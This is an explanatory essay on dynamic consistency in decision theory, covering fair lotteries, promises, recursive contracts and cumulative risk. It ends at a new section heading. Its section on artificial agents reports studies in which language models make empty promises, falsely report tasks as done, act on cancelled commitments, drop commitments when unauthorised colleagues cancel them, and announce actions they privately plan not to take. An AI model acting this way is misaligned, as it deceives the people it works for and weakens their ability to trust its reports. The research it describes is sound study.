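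Benjamin's request has some logic, because the treat, the children and the coin are all still there and the mother has the same options as before. If only what can still happen matters, she should prefer another toss for the same reason she preferred the first. But Benjamin would have kept the treat if he had won the first toss, so granting his request would raise his overall chance to three quarters and lower Abigail's to one quarter. The mother could keep the chances equal by also tossing again whenever Benjamin won, but the loser of the second toss could then use the same argument to demand a third.

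Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, present this as a general dilemma. *Outcome fairness* depends only on what people actually receive, while *process fairness* also depends on what they could expect to receive. When the two differ, someone who values process fairness must give up either dynamic consistency or *consequentialism*, which here means evaluating each branch of a decision tree as if the other branches did not exist. Because "consequentialism" also names a family of moral theories, Hayashi's term for the same requirement, *forward-lookingness*, is clearer.

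Trautmann and Wakker illustrate the dilemma with a game in which a random device proposes how to divide a pie between two people. One of them, the responder, can accept or reject the proposal, and if they reject it, both get nothing. Suppose the device was equally likely to offer the responder the whole pie or none of it, and it offers none. A responder who considers only the outcome finds this unfair and may reject it, but one who still counts the earlier chance of getting everything can accept it. Planning to accept either proposal and then rejecting the bad one violates dynamic consistency, while accepting the bad one because of the earlier chance violates forward-lookingness.

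Trautmann and Wakker expected most people to be inconsistent, because the whole tree is salient before the draw but only the actual result afterwards. In 2010 they knew of no study that had tested this.

### Tickets for two families

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test with 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego. In each task, 20 lottery tickets were divided between two poor families in Kenya, and the family with the winning ticket received a $10 donation. A computer had already assigned ten tickets, and the participant assigned the other ten. Participants saw photographs of similar families but did not know which two were in the lottery, so they had no reason to favour either.

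Suppose the computer has given eight tickets to family A and two to family B. A participant with ten more tickets to divide can make the overall chances equal by giving two to A and eight to B. In the main version of the experiment, participants made several such choices. They then learned, without advance warning, whether the winning ticket was one of their own ten, though not which one. If it was, they could change how they had divided those ten. Dividing them five each gives both families an even chance from then on. But a participant who always does this raises A's overall chance from 50% to 65%, because A also wins with any of the eight tickets the computer gave it.

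In 44.3% of cases, participants equalised the overall chances and then switched to five tickets each. They equalised the overall chances and kept that allocation in only 17.2% of cases. Participants who had already practised making decisions after the news showed essentially the same pattern. Most participants also had firm preferences. In a separate test of their first allocations, 75% refused to move all ten of their tickets to the family they had treated less favourably, although this would have raised the prize by 10 cents. When the increase was $5, 47% still refused.

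Andreoni and colleagues considered three explanations, which predict different behaviour.

| Attitude | After learning that one of their own tickets won | Commitment to the first choice | Instructions given in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants equal overall chances but fails to stick to them | Divides the ten equally | Wants it, if aware of the problem | Keep the first allocation |
| Follows a rule of treating the families equally in each decision | Divides the ten equally | Avoids it | Divide the ten equally |
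| Holds to equal overall chances | Keeps the first allocation | Indifferent | Keep the first allocation |

To distinguish between these explanations, Andreoni and colleagues first let 72 participants give up the opportunity to revise. Participants chose commitment 40.6% of the time and flexibility 30.2% of the time, and were otherwise indifferent. This seems to support the first explanation, but commitment was most popular among people who had never revised in the earlier rounds, who chose it more than 65% of the time. They may have wanted to avoid entering the same choice twice. Those who had twice switched from equal overall chances to five each chose flexibility more than half the time and commitment only 17% of the time.

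Another 46 participants gave instructions in advance for the case in which one of their own tickets won. They asked for five tickets each in 57% of these instructions and kept the overall chances equal in only 16%. Among people who revised after hearing the news, the shares were similar, at 53% and 15%, so those people were not giving in to a temptation that appeared only after the draw. In a survey, several participants said the reasoning behind their revision was the same as before.

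Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people most commonly apply a simple rule of equal treatment to each decision separately. They leave open whether people overlook how this affects the overall chances or notice it and consider it irrelevant. If people overlook it, explaining the 65% to them might change their behaviour. If they consider it irrelevant, they reject the aim of equal overall chances that makes their first allocation look fair.

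### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent who notices that the rest of a plan no longer looks best can respond in three ways, and a variant of the mother's problem shows how they differ. Suppose that, before any toss, the mother can instead give each child a biscuit worth 0.48 of a treat. If she tosses and Benjamin wins, he eats the treat immediately. If Abigail wins, there is time for one more toss. The mother wants to maximise the sum of the square roots of the children's expected benefits.

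| Plan | Abigail can expect | Benjamin can expect | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss once and accept the result | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| Give each child a biscuit | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.39 |
| Toss, and toss again if Abigail wins | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.37 |
| Give Abigail the treat | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

If Abigail wins the toss and the mother considers only what can still happen, giving Abigail the treat scores 1.00 and tossing again scores 1.41.

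A *naive* chooser takes whatever looks best at each point, without asking whether the rest of the plan will still look best later. The naive mother tosses the coin because she expects to accept the result. When Abigail wins, the mother tosses again. The plan she actually follows therefore scores 1.37, worse than the biscuits she turned down.

A *sophisticated* chooser predicts these later choices and treats them as fixed. *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2010) quotes Strotz's description of this as choosing "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow". The sophisticated mother knows that she would toss again if Abigail won, so she rules out the plan worth 1.41 and hands out biscuits, which is worth 1.39. This is backward induction, except that the later choice it predicts need not be the best one for the plan as a whole.

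A *resolute* chooser, in McClennen's sense, picks the best plan at the start and carries it out. The resolute mother tosses once and gives the treat to the winner, which gives a value of 1.41.

Resolute choice does best and naive choice does worst by the standard the mother applied at the start. But this comparison assumes that her standard still applies after the toss, which a defender of forward-lookingness denies. On the defender's view, the resolute mother accepts 1.00 when she could have had 1.41.

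Sophistication can be costly in other ways too. In one of Siniscalchi's examples, a person can secure a million dollars whichever of 100 numbered balls comes up, provided that she declines a gamble if the number is 11 or lower. She foresees that she would take the gamble, so she chooses a certain $900,000 instead, which is $100,000 less than her preferred plan would have paid.

Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, uses an example of Hammond's to compare naive and sophisticated choice. A person would most like to drink for a while and then stop, but cannot stop after starting. The naive person drinks and becomes addicted, while the sophisticated person never starts. The person may be unable to keep to a plan to stop, because alcohol changes what they want. The mother's standard, by contrast, is the same before and after the toss,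 and she only has to decide whether to apply it to the whole decision tree or to what remains of it.

She could also ask a neighbour to hold the treat and give it to the winner. This works, but Etchart-Vincent points out that such precommitment adds a new option to the problem. It does not settle what to do when nobody else can enforce the plan.

### Why the first toss might still count

Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, argue that a sophisticated person can also be resolute. They suggest that a half chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good itself, as it is in the square-root measure. They also regard a chance as valuable in itself, whether or not the person gets the good. Tossing again would take away part of the benefit the first toss gave Abigail. A mother who understands this will want to accept the result after the toss and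 can predict that she will, so she does not need the biscuits.

They apply this argument to a harder case, in which the decision maker is tempted to abandon the draw. The decision maker can give a good to Rosa, who would get 1 unit from it, or toss a coin between Bill and Gina, with a small loss that leaves the winner with 0.9 units. Before the toss, the coin scores 2 × √0.45 = 1.34 on the square-root measure, and giving the good to Rosa scores 1. After Bill wins, giving it to him scores only √0.9 = 0.95, and giving it to Rosa still scores 1. But if the decision maker gives it to Rosa, Bill and Gina never had a real chance. Someone who values chances therefore has a reason to give it to Bill, even though Rosa would gain more.

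It is less clear that a lost chance benefits the loser. Benjamin goes without the treat either way, and he may feel worse for having hoped. But Abigail would have a legitimate complaint about a second toss, and that is enough reason to keep to the result even if the chance did not benefit Benjamin. She risked losing the first toss on equal terms, and he would not have faced a second if he had won. Another explanation, which Bradley and Stefánsson consider compatible with theirs, is that the winner now owns the good and the loser no longer has any claim to it.

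Caring about fair chances also affects when a person should want information. If the mother sees that the coin has landed heads before she has decided who wins on heads, it can no longer give both children a chance. She should therefore avoid looking, even though the information is free. Critics often treat such avoidance as a sign of irrationality. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this begs the question, because if it is reasonable to care about how chances are distributed, it is also reasonable to avoid information that would prevent one from equalising them.

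### Putting fairness into the outcome

In response to Diamond's example, the philosopher John Broome instead defended including any unfairness in the description of the outcome, as in the parent's reply to Hammond. The mother can then prefer tossing without violating independence or statewise dominance, because the two policies no longer have equally good results on heads.

This response also deals with Benjamin's request. Giving Abigail the treat completes a fair draw, while a second toss would make the draw unfair. If outcomes are described this way, a mother who considers only future outcomes accepts the result of the first toss. Bradley and Stefánsson observe that forward-lookingness then holds at least formally, although the outcome now contains facts about the past. They add that one must use the same descriptions when the mother decides everything in advance, or the two situations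 are no longer comparable.

But redescription does not let a planner solve each branch separately. Abigail's treat on heads counts as the result of a fair toss only if Benjamin would get it on tails, so the planner must still decide together who gets the treat on heads and who gets it on tails.

The general worry that redescription can explain away any violation of the theory applies here too. A mother who secretly favours Benjamin could say that Abigail winning on the first toss is a worse outcome than Abigail winning on the second. A participant in the ticket experiment could likewise value dividing the remaining tickets equally at every opportunity.

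Broome's answer was to treat two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This rules out many contrived descriptions, but it requires first deciding whether the fairness of a toss is a good reason for a preference. The independence axiom cannot settle that question because one must describe the outcomes before applying it, so the dispute over Diamond's example is as much about fairness as about the axioms.

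### Whether an earlier plan has any authority

Resolute choice also faces the objection that a plan made yesterday cannot bind a rational person today. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends *time-slice rationality*, the view that what is rational for a person at a time depends only on their mental states at that time. On this view, changing one's mind is not irrational merely because it conflicts with an earlier plan, and having made the plan is not in itself a reason to follow it.

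Time-slice rationality does not require the mother to toss again, however, because her present values can concern past events. If she remembers the toss and cares that Abigail won it fairly, she has a present reason to give Abigail the treat. Fairness is a better defence of keeping to the result than resolve alone, because it also applies to people who did not make the resolution. If the mother has to leave just after the toss and the children's father takes over, her resolve gives him no reason to give Abigail the treat, but Abigail's fair win gives him as much reason as it gives the mother.

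Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, reaches a similar position for collective decisions. He accepts that an individual may reasonably ignore the past, but argues that a society cannot. In a variant of Aesop's fable, the Ant and the Grasshopper each have 2 units of food in summer. The Ant eats one and saves one, while the Grasshopper eats both. If they divide the remaining unit equally in winter, the Ant ends up with 1.5 units overall and the Grasshopper with 2.5. Equal division looks fair if one considers only winter onward, and the case for letting the Ant keep the food depends on what happened in summer.

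Hayashi also warns against becoming a "slave" of the past. If the mother refuses a second toss only because her earlier judgement prescribed it, she is not considering whether refusing is still right. He therefore imposes two requirements. Later judgements must agree with earlier ones, and they must themselves have whatever property made the earlier judgement attractive, such as an aversion to inequality. The weight given to each person may change with events.

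One family of welfare functions that meets both requirements has the form

$$W = -\sum_i a_i e^{-\lambda U_i},$$

where $U_i$ is what person $i$ can expect, $a_i$ is that person's weight, and a higher $\lambda$ means a stronger aversion to inequality. For the mother, set both weights to 1 and choose $\lambda$ so that $e^{-\lambda}$ is 1/16. The function is then $-(16^{-U_A} + 16^{-U_B})$. Tossing once scores −0.5, tossing again whenever Abigail wins scores −0.625, and always choosing Abigail scores −1.06.

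Now suppose that Abigail wins. On tails, which had a probability of one half, she would have received nothing and Benjamin would have received 1. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be what the children can expect from here on. Their expectations from the start were therefore $x_A/2$ for Abigail and $x_B/2 + 1/2$ for Benjamin. Putting these into the original function gives

$$W = -\left(4^{-x_A} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,4^{-x_B}\right).$$

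The new function has the same form as the old one, but Benjamin's weight is only a quarter of Abigail's because of what he would have received on tails. Giving Abigail the treat scores −0.5 and tossing again scores −0.625, so the mother has a reason now to refuse Benjamin's request.

The planner also becomes less averse to inequality, since $\lambda$ is multiplied by the probability of what has happened. With the original function, giving 2 units to one person and none to another is only as good as giving each of them 0.25. After an event with a probability of one in a hundred, if both people's weights are still equal, it is as good as giving each of them 0.99. The planner would then accept extreme inequality to raise the total by little more than 1%. Someone who thinks that inequality after an unlikely disaster matters as much as any other inequality would have to reject this way of staying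 consistent.

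## Promises and plans that cease to look best

A promise, like a fair toss, can change what a person ought to do while leaving the rest of the situation unchanged. Promises raise two problems. The first is that keeping a promise may matter in itself, so that what a person ought to do now depends on what she did earlier. The second is that promising may simply be useful, because people cooperate with someone whose word they trust, but by the time she has to keep the promise, she already has the benefit and only the burden is left.

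Someone who secretly promises a dying friend to look after his papers faces only the moral problem, since nobody can reward or punish her. A government that announces low inflation may face only the practical problem, because its ministers want the public to believe the announcement but need not think that departing from it is wrong in itself.

### A promise at harvest time

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that neighbours could not exchange help with their harvests without a practice of promising, as Liberman explains in *Consequentialism and Promises* (2020). Suppose Nora's field ripens this week and Owen's next week. Owen's help would make Nora better off by 5, and helping him in return would make her worse off by 3. She promises to return the help.

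| What happens | Nora, week one | Nora, week two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen helps and Nora keeps her promise | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Owen helps and Nora breaks her promise | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Owen refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Nora re-optimises in week two, she compares −3 with 0 and stays at home. Owen foresees this and refuses to help, so she ends up with 0. A neighbour with a reputation for reliability would have gained 2.

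Nora's rewards are an ordinary sum, and the state in week two includes everything she cares about. Yet the best plan that Owen would accept ends with an act worth −3 when 0 is available. The exchange proof of Bellman's principle fails here because it assumes that the rest of a plan can be replaced without changing the beginning. If Nora replaces "help Owen" with "stay at home", the beginning changes too, because Owen's decision in week one depends on what he expects her to do in week two. Resolute choice would solve her problem if Owen could tell that she was resolute.

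Now suppose that breaking a promise is a moral loss of 4 for Nora, whether or not anyone finds out. What she should do in week two then depends on whether she made the promise.

| State in week two | Help Owen | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Owen's field is ripe, promise outstanding | −3 | −4 |
| Owen's field is ripe, no promise | −3 | 0 |

If the state records only that Owen's field is ripe, no single act is best in it. Backward induction works once the state also records whether a promise is outstanding. Week two is worth −3 with the promise and 0 without it. Owen can predict that Nora will come, so promising is worth 5 − 3 = 2. Not promising is worth 0, so Nora makes the promise and keeps it.

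The moral penalty for breaking the promise must exceed 3, the burden of keeping it, but it need not be absolute. If Nora hurts her back and helping would be a burden of 6, breaking the promise, with its penalty of 4, is the lesser evil. Philosophers call such an obligation *pro tanto*, meaning that it binds unless something weightier overrides it. If the chance of injury is one fifth and Owen accepts that risk, her promise is worth 5 − (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4) = 1.8 on average.

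A value of this kind solves the practical problem only for someone who really holds it. If Nora only pretends to care about her word, she still loses nothing by staying at home in week two.

### Time-inconsistent policy

Governments can be in the same position as Nora, even if everyone agrees on their goals and these never change. The economists Kydland and Prescott showed this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In their two-period case, the government chooses policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the public makes decisions $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $S$ measures how well society does. Because people look ahead, their first decision depends on the policy they expect later, so $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Their second decision is $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$.

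Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if the government's choice in each period is the best one, given past decisions and given that it will choose later policies in the same way. This is sophisticated choice. In the second period $x_1$ is already fixed, so a consistent government chooses $\pi_2$ to satisfy

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} = 0.$$

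The best plan from the start must also take account of how the expected $\pi_2$ influences $x_1$. Its condition has an extra term on the left:

$$\frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right].$$

A consistent policy is therefore optimal only if this term is zero, which means that either the later policy has no effect on the earlier decision or a change in the earlier decision makes no difference to society.

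One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. Suppose the houses are worth 3 to their owners, a flood would cost the owners 8, and dams would cost the public 5. Once the houses are there, the government builds the dams, because 5 is less than 8. People foresee this and build, so society ends up with 3 − 5 = −2. If the government could credibly refuse to build dams, or if the law banned the houses, the result would be 0.

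Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose unemployment is 5 plus expected inflation minus actual inflation, and society wants to minimise the sum of squared inflation and squared unemployment.

| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
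| 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

If people expect no inflation, the government's best choice is to create 2.5% inflation. People who understand this will not expect zero. The government's best choice matches their expectation only at 5%, where unemployment is no lower than it would be with stable prices.

According to Kydland and Prescott, the problem arises because nothing makes later policymakers take into account how people's expectations of their policy influenced earlier decisions. A consistent government considers the whole future, so shortsightedness is not the cause. They recommended fixed rules and concluded that control theory, which includes dynamic programming, could not apply to economic planning when people form rational expectations.

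### Promised utility as a state variable

That conclusion about the method was too pessimistic. *Recursive Contracts* (Marcet and Marimon, 1994) traces the failure to ordinary dynamic programming's condition that only the past can limit what a planner can do now. Nora's future act limits her present options, because she cannot get Owen's help unless she will help him later. Economists restored backward induction by making the promise part of the state.

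*On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* (Spear and Srivastava, 1987) studies an employer and an employee who deal with each other repeatedly. It uses the utility that the employee can expect from the current period on as a state variable, which reduces the many-period problem to a single-period one. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) applies a similar idea to games whose players cannot fully observe each other's acts. It works with the set of all values that the players can obtain in equilibrium, each of which combines a present payoff with promised future values from the same set. The paper also gives an iterative procedure for computing this set.

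Golosov, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2016), in *Recursive Contracts and Endogenously Incomplete Markets*, explain the method for a planner who insures people against needs that only they can observe. The following two-period case has the same structure.

A relief fund serves many households over two seasons. It has 55 parcels per household in total and can store what it does not use. This season half the households have low need and half have high need, but only the household itself knows its need. A household with low need gets a utility of $0.5\sqrt{c}$ from $c$ parcels, and one with high need gets $1.5\sqrt{c}$. Next season every household will get a utility of $\sqrt{c}$ from $c$ parcels.

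Let $u_L$ and $u_H$ be the square roots of the number of parcels the fund gives this season to households reporting low and high need, respectively, and let $w_L$ and $w_H$ be the utility it promises them for next season. The fund can find the best plan in four steps.

1. **Solve the last season.** Delivering a promised utility of $w$ takes $w^2$ parcels. The fund needs to know only $w$, not what the household reported earlier.
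2. **Write down the first season's problem.** The fund looks for the cheapest way to give households an average utility of $v$ over both seasons. It minimises the average cost, $\tfrac12(u_L^2 + w_L^2) + \tfrac12(u_H^2 + w_H^2)$, under two constraints. The *promise-keeping constraint* makes present and promised utility add up to $v$:

   $$\tfrac12(0.5u_L + w_L) + \tfrac12(1.5u_H + w_H) = v.$$

   The truth-telling constraint ensures that a household with low need gains nothing by claiming high need:

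   $$0.5u_L + w_L \ge 0.5u_H + w_H.$$

3. **Solve it.** Attach a multiplier of $2a$ to the promise-keeping constraint and $\mu$ to the truth-telling constraint. Setting the derivatives to zero gives $u_L = 0.5(a+\mu)$, $w_L = a+\mu$, $u_H = 1.5a - 0.5\mu$ and $w_H = a-\mu$. The truth-telling constraint holds with equality, so $\mu = 0.2a$. The plan then costs $2.2a^2$ parcels per household and yields a utility of $2.2a$. With 55 parcels, $a$ is 5, $\mu$ is 1 and $v$ is 11.
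4. **Carry the plan out forwards.** The fund reads off this season's parcels from the report, records the promise, and delivers it next season.

| Report | Parcels now | Parcels later | Utility now | Promised utility | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low need | 9 | 36 | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| High need | 49 | 16 | 10.5 | 4 | 14.5 |

A low-need household that claimed high need would get 0.5 × 7 + 4 = 7.5, the same as for telling the truth. A high-need household has no reason to lie either, since claiming low need would give it only 1.5 × 3 + 6 = 10.5.

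In the second season, all households have the same need, but the fund owes some of them a utility of 6 and others 4. If it re-optimised, it would give everyone 26 parcels, which would raise average utility that season from 5 to about 5.1. But if households foresaw this, they would all claim high need, because doing so would no longer reduce what they received later. The best the fund could then do would be to give every household 27.5 parcels each season, for a total utility of 10.49 instead of 11.

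With more periods, each promise $w$ becomes the next period's $v$, and the planner must meet it with a mixture of present utility and new promises. In the notation of Golosov and colleagues, with $\pi(\theta)$ for the probability of need $\theta$ and $\beta$ for the discount factor, the constraint at every stage is

$$v = \sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\left[\theta u(\theta) + \beta w(\theta)\right].$$

Twenty seasons with two possible reports each produce more than a million histories. If needs in different seasons are independent, one number per household can replace its whole history.

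Marcet and Marimon record the multipliers instead of the promised utility, and call this kind of record a *co-state*. In the relief fund, $\mu$ is 1, so the promises of 6 and 4 are 5 + 1 and 5 − 1. The household that reported low need gains weight in next season's decision, and the other loses it. The co-state starts at zero because there are no earlier promises, whereas the planner does not know the right initial promised utility until after solving the problem.

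Their original theory assumes full information. In one of its examples, several partners invest together and any of them may leave. Whenever a partner would otherwise leave, the planner permanently increases that partner's weight. The later version, published under the same title in 2019, confirms that the solution to such problems does not satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation. The solution does satisfy a similar equation once the state includes the co-state.

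These methods find the best plan but give the planner no reason to keep to it. Golosov and colleagues assume that the planner can commit. Marcet and Marimon describe time inconsistency as the temptation to reset the co-state to zero, which the planner can do at any time. Giving moral weight to broken promises could supply a reason to keep to the plan, and the weight might not have to be large, since the relief fund gains only about 0.1 per household by breaking its promises.

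### What a record of promises must contain

In Nora's case the record was a single yes-or-no entry, but computer scientists usually represent a commitment as a list of parts. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists who owes what to whom, and under what condition. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a time window and the means of release.

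The record must show who is owed the promise because only that person, or someone they authorise, can release the promisor. If Owen's cousin tells Nora not to bother, she still has to come. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) notes that most theories also require some form of *uptake*, such as the promisee's acceptance.

The exact words of a promise do not reliably show its conditions. In *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind describe Leo, who promises a model ship to Karen, a fellow collector. Karen then loses all interest in models and wants the ship for firewood, so Leo no longer has to give it to her. Eve promises to wear a red jacket so that Joel can find her in a crowd. She may wear an equally visible yellow coat instead if she tells him in time.

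Riedener and Schwind explain such cases by the *point* of a promise. The point is the reason to act for the promisee's sake that the promisor communicates when promising. The strength of the obligation also depends on this reason. If a violinist has promised a neighbour not to play on Sundays, her obligation weakens as the neighbour goes deaf. A planner must therefore store the point along with the promised act, and the state must include any later facts that affect the point.

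Promises can also conflict. Suppose Nora has promised to help Owen on Saturday and is considering promising Petra the same day. Helping Petra would also have a value of −3, and breaking the promise to her would have a value of −6. If Nora made both promises, she would help Petra and break her promise to Owen, for a total of −7 instead of −3. The second promise is worth making only if it brings her more than 4, whereas anything above 3 would be enough without the promise to Owen. The record therefore affects which promises she should make as well as which she should keep.

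A planner should not delete a promise after breaking it because, as Riedener and Schwind point out, the promisor usually owes an apology and sometimes reparation. Any further obligation depends on whether the point of the promise survives. A father who promised his children not to smoke, but smoked at a party, must still avoid smoking afterwards. A woman who promised her partner to be faithful, but ended the relationship by having an affair, does not have to remain celibate.

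Amends must not be too easy, however. If Nora lost only 0.5 by apologising, and the apology cancelled the whole moral loss of 4, she would do better to break the promise and apologise than to keep it and lose 3. Owen would foresee this and refuse to help. For Nora to stay reliable, more than 2.5 of the moral loss must remain after she apologises.

### Why promises bind

The information a planner has to record also depends on why promises bind. On *expectation theories*, breaking a promise is wrong because it disappoints expectations that the promisor deliberately created. In T. M. Scanlon's version, the promisee wants assurance and receives it. A planner who accepts this view would have to keep track of what the promisee believes. The view also makes it hard to explain why anyone should keep a promise to someone who has died.

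On *normative power theories*, promising directly creates the obligation. David Owens argues that a promise gives the promisee authority over what the promisor does, and that people often want this authority for its own sake. The record then needs to show that the promise was made and accepted, whatever the promisee now expects.

Joseph Raz holds that a promise is also an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. This differs from a moral penalty of 4, which any large enough gain can outweigh. On Raz's view, Nora's wish for a quiet Saturday would not count, however strong it was, but an injured back might.

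These theories all give the past promise some authority. *Act consequentialism*, which judges each act by its overall consequences, seems by contrast to recommend re-optimising. Liberman discusses a case from W. D. Ross in which keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the promisee, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else, after counting the damage to trust. Ross thought one extra unit was not enough to justify breaking the promise.

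Some consequentialists, such as Peter Singer, accept that one should break a promise when doing so is clearly better overall. Henry Sidgwick thought breaking a promise would rarely be better, because people depend so heavily on being able to trust each other. Alastair Norcross suggests that the intuition that one should still keep the promise is about character, since someone with a good commitment to keeping promises would find it hard to break one, even when breaking it was right.

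Liberman doubts that these replies cover every case. She imagines a passenger on a delayed flight who promises a stranger that she will write a bad review of the airline. The stranger will never know whether she does, and the review will make no difference. Liberman thinks the passenger still has a weak obligation to write it, but admits that committed consequentialists will probably disagree.

D. H. Hodgson argued in 1967 that promising could not begin in a world of perfect utilitarians. People would expect someone to keep a promise only if they thought that person had a reason to keep it, and the person would have that reason only if others expected them to keep it. For a similar reason, Nora could not get Owen's help. Liberman replies that utilitarians can support a social convention of promising because it benefits everyone. But it does not follow that someone should keep a particular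 promise when breaking it would do more good.

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, had tried to close this gap by distinguishing the justification of a practice from the justification of an act within it. Nora would compare the practice of keeping promises, worth 2, with the practice of deciding afresh each time, worth 0. Within the first practice, she would no longer choose what to do by comparing −3 with 0. This changes what she optimises, much as resolute choice does, and a critic can still ask why she should follow the practice after Owen has helped.

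Philip Pettit has suggested that consequentialists can also treat promise-keeping as good in itself, which is similar to giving Nora a moral cost of breach. Peter Railton objects that consequentialism is supposed to explain moral value through non-moral goods such as pleasure and friendship, but the value of keeping a promise is already moral. Another difficulty is that if everyone's promises count equally, Nora should break hers whenever this would lead two other people to keep similar ones. Michael Smith avoids this result by making the value *agent-relative*, so that each person has a special reason to keep their own promises. The moral cost of 4 in the harvest example is also agent-relative because it applies only to Nora's own breaches.

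Michael Cholbi argues in *A plethora of promises — or none at all* that utilitarians may also have to *make* more promises than most people think necessary. If promising produces more good than not promising, as it does for Nora, it becomes a duty. Liberman accepts that there will be some such duties, but thinks they will be less common than Cholbi suggests because people often want others to promise freely.

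### Commitments made by artificial agents

Researchers have built several of these ideas into automated planners. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (2017) defines a *probabilistic commitment* by a set of target states, a deadline and a probability. The agent may be uncertain which of several Markov decision processes it is in. Its policy must reach a target state at the deadline with at least the promised probability in every one of those processes. Such a policy may have to depend on the history.

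*Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (2020) applies this idea to two agents. A provider promises to bring about something that a recipient needs, by a certain time and with at least a certain probability. Among the policies that keep this promise, the provider chooses the one with the highest reward for itself. The promise therefore constrains the provider's plan, and there is no penalty for breaking it that the provider could weigh against other rewards.

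The probability is calculated from the start, so what the provider may do on one branch can depend on what she would do on the others. Suppose Nora promises to help Owen with probability at least 0.9, and the chance of rain is 0.1. She can meet this commitment by helping if it stays dry and staying at home if it rains. She may stay at home in the rain only because she would have helped on a dry day.

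In more recent experiments, Wei and colleagues placed six language models in a simulated workplace chat. In each episode, the model promised a colleague it would do something, such as book a room once the agenda was final. In most episodes, someone later tried to cancel the promise, and the correct response depended on whether that person had the authority to release the model from it.

When it wasn't told who could cancel the promise, Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 69% of runs after the person it was owed to had directly cancelled it. In the transcripts, it acknowledged the cancellation, then carried out the promise anyway a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an unauthorised colleague cancelled it, and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped it in 83%.

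Wei and colleagues then supplied the missing information one piece at a time. Stating the rule about release made the larger models less likely to drop promises wrongly, but it did little to stop the smaller ones from carrying out cancelled promises. Telling models who the promise was owed to did not reduce this second error either, and made it more frequent in three of the four models tested. A record of whether the promise was still in force did reduce it.

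Models could also keep such a record themselves. When they kept a ledger of their commitments, four out of five stopped acting on cancelled promises. For GPT-6 Luna, adding the ledger to a written policy on release from promises raised accuracy from 49% to 83%. The model needed both a record of the current state and a rule for using it.

A record is useful only if the agent will be there to read it. A chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it cannot send a reminder tomorrow, and Tang and colleagues call a promise to do so an *empty commitment*. They tested models on 293 requests to do something later, such as send a reminder. When models had no suitable tools and were not told about this limitation, 45.9% of responses from four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters made empty promises or falsely reported that the task was already done. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4% of responses.

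Telling the open-weight models when they would run cut these failures nearly in half, but had no effect when a scheduling tool was available. All the models sometimes promised an action without using the tool that would have made it happen.

Other experiments test whether models keep promises when breaking them would bring a better result. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, let nine leading models publicly announce an action before playing a one-shot game. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios, and most did so without any sign in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. This rate includes departures that benefited others as well as selfish ones.

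In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues also asked three models for a private plan before each announcement, over ten rounds of each game. When a model later departed from its announcement, the departure was usually already in its private plan. Where deception was most common, this was true in more than 90% of cases. The models had therefore mostly announced things they did not plan to do, rather than abandoning plans that had ceased to look best. A better record of promises would not prevent this kind of deception.

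The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and deviate almost every time in another. Models also differed in whether they treated announcements as binding. When they played together, this difference led to unequal payoffs in all ten rounds.

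## Acceptable risks that add up to an unacceptable one

A risk that causes no harm may leave no trace, unlike an unkept promise, which leaves an obligation. Suppose that a 1% chance of seriously injuring someone is acceptable if enough good comes of the act. Someone who takes 100 independent risks of this kind has about a 63% chance of injuring at least one person ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$). Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the limit applies to each act or to the whole course of action. The table compares a limit of 1% on each act with a limit of 5% on the whole course.

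| Number of acts | Chance of at least one injury | 1% limit on each act | 5% limit on the whole course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Within | Within |
| 5 | 4.9% | Within | Within |
| 6 | 5.9% | Within | Over |
| 100 | 63% | Within | Over |

A limit on the risk of each act preserves optimal substructure. The planner can exclude the acts that are too risky and use backward induction on the rest, because what is permissible today does not depend on what happened yesterday. A limit on the total risk of a plan does not preserve it, because earlier acts affect which later ones are permissible. A sixth act may be no riskier than the first but still be impermissible because the first five have used up the allowance. The tourist who may not visit a town twice is restricted in the same way by the towns already visited.

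### Two skiers

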